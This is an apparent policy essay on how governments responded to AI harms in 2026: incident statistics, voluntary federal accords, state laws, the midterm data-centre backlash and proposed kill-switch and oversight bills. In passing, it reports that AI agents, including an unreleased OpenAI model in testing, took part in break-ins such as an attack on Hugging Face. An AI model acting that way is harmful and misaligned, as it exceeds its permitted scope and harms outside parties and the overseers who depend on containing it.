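Famous cases make a response look more likely than it is. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the usual outcome. It records what happened after 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of harm and controversy involving AI and algorithms.

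| What followed | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| A public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| An investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Fines, charges, dismissals or other penalties | 114 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| A change in law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |

The 79 changes include companies' internal policies, such as TikTok's decision to publish a Dutch version of its privacy policy after users complained. Governments and regulators were involved in 54 cases, or about 5% of all incidents. South Korea, for example, banned possession of sexually exploitative deepfakes.

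The 5% figure is rough. The database relies mainly on news reports, so it misses obscure incidents that probably led to no laws and would lower the percentage. But it covers incidents recorded before December 2024, and counting laws that came later would raise the percentage. The count also doesn't distinguish laws that an incident caused from laws that were already in progress.

An AI model did most of the classification, and when people checked a sample, it was right 87% of the time about which responses had occurred. If it had wrongly detected a change in law or policy in 13% of incidents, it would have produced about 138 false reports. The total was only 79, so its rate of false detections in this category must have been lower, but a few dozen mistakes would still greatly alter that total.

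The count also doesn't show how much public fear contributes to regulation. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare the 95 incidents that caused an outcry with the other 965, and control for severity, because worse incidents are more likely to lead to both outcry and new law.

### Washington's voluntary response in 2026

Quinnipiac polled Americans in September, after the AI agent break-ins. So few opposed independent safety standards for AI developers that opponents must have been a minority in both parties.

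The federal government had taken a first step in June with an executive order asking companies to give it up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

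On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful systems. The FRONTIER Act covers transparency, audits and incident reports. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act and to hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Neither bill had become law by early December.

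Instead, on 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord. It has four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

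The next month, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It also told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Fixed dates make it easier to see whether a company has met its commitments, though the accord sets no penalty for missing them.

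In the toughest federal action, the Federal Trade Commission used existing law to open an investigation of several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony and documents.

### States and the European Union

California passed its main law on advanced AI in 2025, the year before the break-ins. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also acted early, with a law on AI in video job interviews. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) lists that law among policy changes that high-profile incidents helped bring about. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that state laws, including those of California and Illinois, will remain the standard companies must meet.

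Most state AI bills fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 131 enacted, or 12%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group argues that state laws are a confusing patchwork, so it has a reason to favor a high count.

The European Union instead delayed some of its AI rules. A law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission had proposed a delay the previous November, and the break-ins became public too late to affect the law. The postponed duties mostly concern uses such as recruitment and policing. The law also added bans on AI-generated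 intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, where the harm is easy to picture and hardly anyone will defend the product.

### Data centres and the midterm elections

On 3 November, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The share who called them crucial or major was 65% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

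Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and voted against the industry on all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The measures included bans, moratoriums and limits on energy use.

People voting on these measures may not have been thinking about AI agents. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 13% a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Data centres still met every condition for a rule, because people could see them, a moratorium is a simple proposal, and towns and counties have power over what companies build there. Voters who worried about runaway AI had no comparable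 measure on their ballots.

The survey also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. Some of these opponents may have adopted their candidate's view instead of choosing a candidate who shared theirs. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that voters ranked the economy and high prices above data centres as concerns.

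An official can respond to public fear without much changing, as happened in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott, who had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. The state kept issuing some through an automatic system, which officials shut down only after an advocacy group discovered the permits. Abbott lost the election despite the announcement.

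### Why Congress had not acted

One explanation for the weak federal response is that people may tell pollsters they want rules for AI but vote on other issues. This was plausible before the election, when Wisconsin voters in one poll ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The exit poll makes it less convincing, but NBC asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter angry about her electricity bill could have given the same answer as one afraid of superintelligence. The record of the new Congress, which first meets in January 2027, will be a better test.

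Lobbying is another explanation, but the industry lost several important fights. In July 2025, the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. In 2026, the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, and he signed it. The best example of a blocked bill is a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it passed a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. The industry's defeats do not rule lobbying out, because companies may have more influence in private conversations with the president's staff than in public letters.

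Supporters of the ban on state laws also said it would help America keep pace with China (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). But rivalry with China can also lead to stricter rules. On 29 October 2026, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped to get restricted Nvidia chips into China. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted firms on 23 November, and that leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The China argument therefore affects which rules politicians favour, and it works best against rules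 that would slow American companies.

Whether officials already hold licensing power explains the speed of a response better than any of these factors. Ducey, the DMV and the Commerce Department could all act within a month of the bad news because they already had the power to grant or withhold permission. No federal agency had clear legal power to stop the release of an AI model. The U.S. office that tests models has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

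This explanation is incomplete, because somebody decided not to create the power. California had a permit system for driverless cars before Cruise's crash because its legislature had asked for rules years earlier. Trump could have asked Congress for similar authority over AI models but preferred what he called "self-policing". His opposition and the lack of an agency that could act without him seem to be the best explanation of what happened in 2026.

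Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that in 2027 Democrats will still have too few votes to end a Senate filibuster or override a veto. By Lau and colleagues' figures, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto. But they can hold hearings and demand documents without Republican help.

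Congress now has stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the rewritten FRONTIER Act with two newer bills, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, companies have been waiting for permission that the June order does not legally require. SAFE, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

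### Hasty rules and neglected dangers

Critics of regulation fear that frightened politicians will write bad rules, and the AI Kill Switch Act is a good example for their case. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

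The mismatch may have come from attaching an existing proposal to a new problem, rather than from haste. Few people draft a detailed bill in two days, so the sponsors may have had most of it ready, as Kingdon would expect. Either way, it remained only a bill, and Congress had months to correct it. Slow legislatures protect the public from rash laws in this way, though they also delay good ones.

Fear of robotaxis did not lead to sweeping rules either. Arizona and California each suspended one company and let others continue. That restraint looks wise now that Waymo's cars have a much lower crash rate than human drivers. If Arizona had permanently banned all driverless cars after Herzberg's death, more people might have been hurt on its roads.

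There is stronger evidence that officials neglect dangers until something frightens them. Arizona allowed cars with no driver in the same month that a car with a safety driver killed someone. California's utilities commission let robotaxis expand without the conditions San Francisco had asked for. Dutch parents complained for years before their government believed them. In each case, there was a warning or complaint before the public was alarmed, and officials paid too little attention to it.

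Fear is still a poor guide to which dangers should be regulated. It helped English pupils within four days because their loss was sudden and shared, but it did little for Dutch families who lost much more. Fear can also produce rules that do less than they seem to. Xiao and colleagues describe a New York City law that requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software but not to fix any bias found.

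Stix and Maas argue that applying existing rules to a new AI problem is often better than waiting for new ones, even if the fit is imperfect. Their argument is most convincing when officials can easily reverse the decision, as with a suspended permit. A permanent law needs more care because it may outlast the fear and the technology that prompted it.

The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous system almost immediately, but most of its other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The emergency power would cover some of the gap, but only if the Secretary were willing to use it against an American company.
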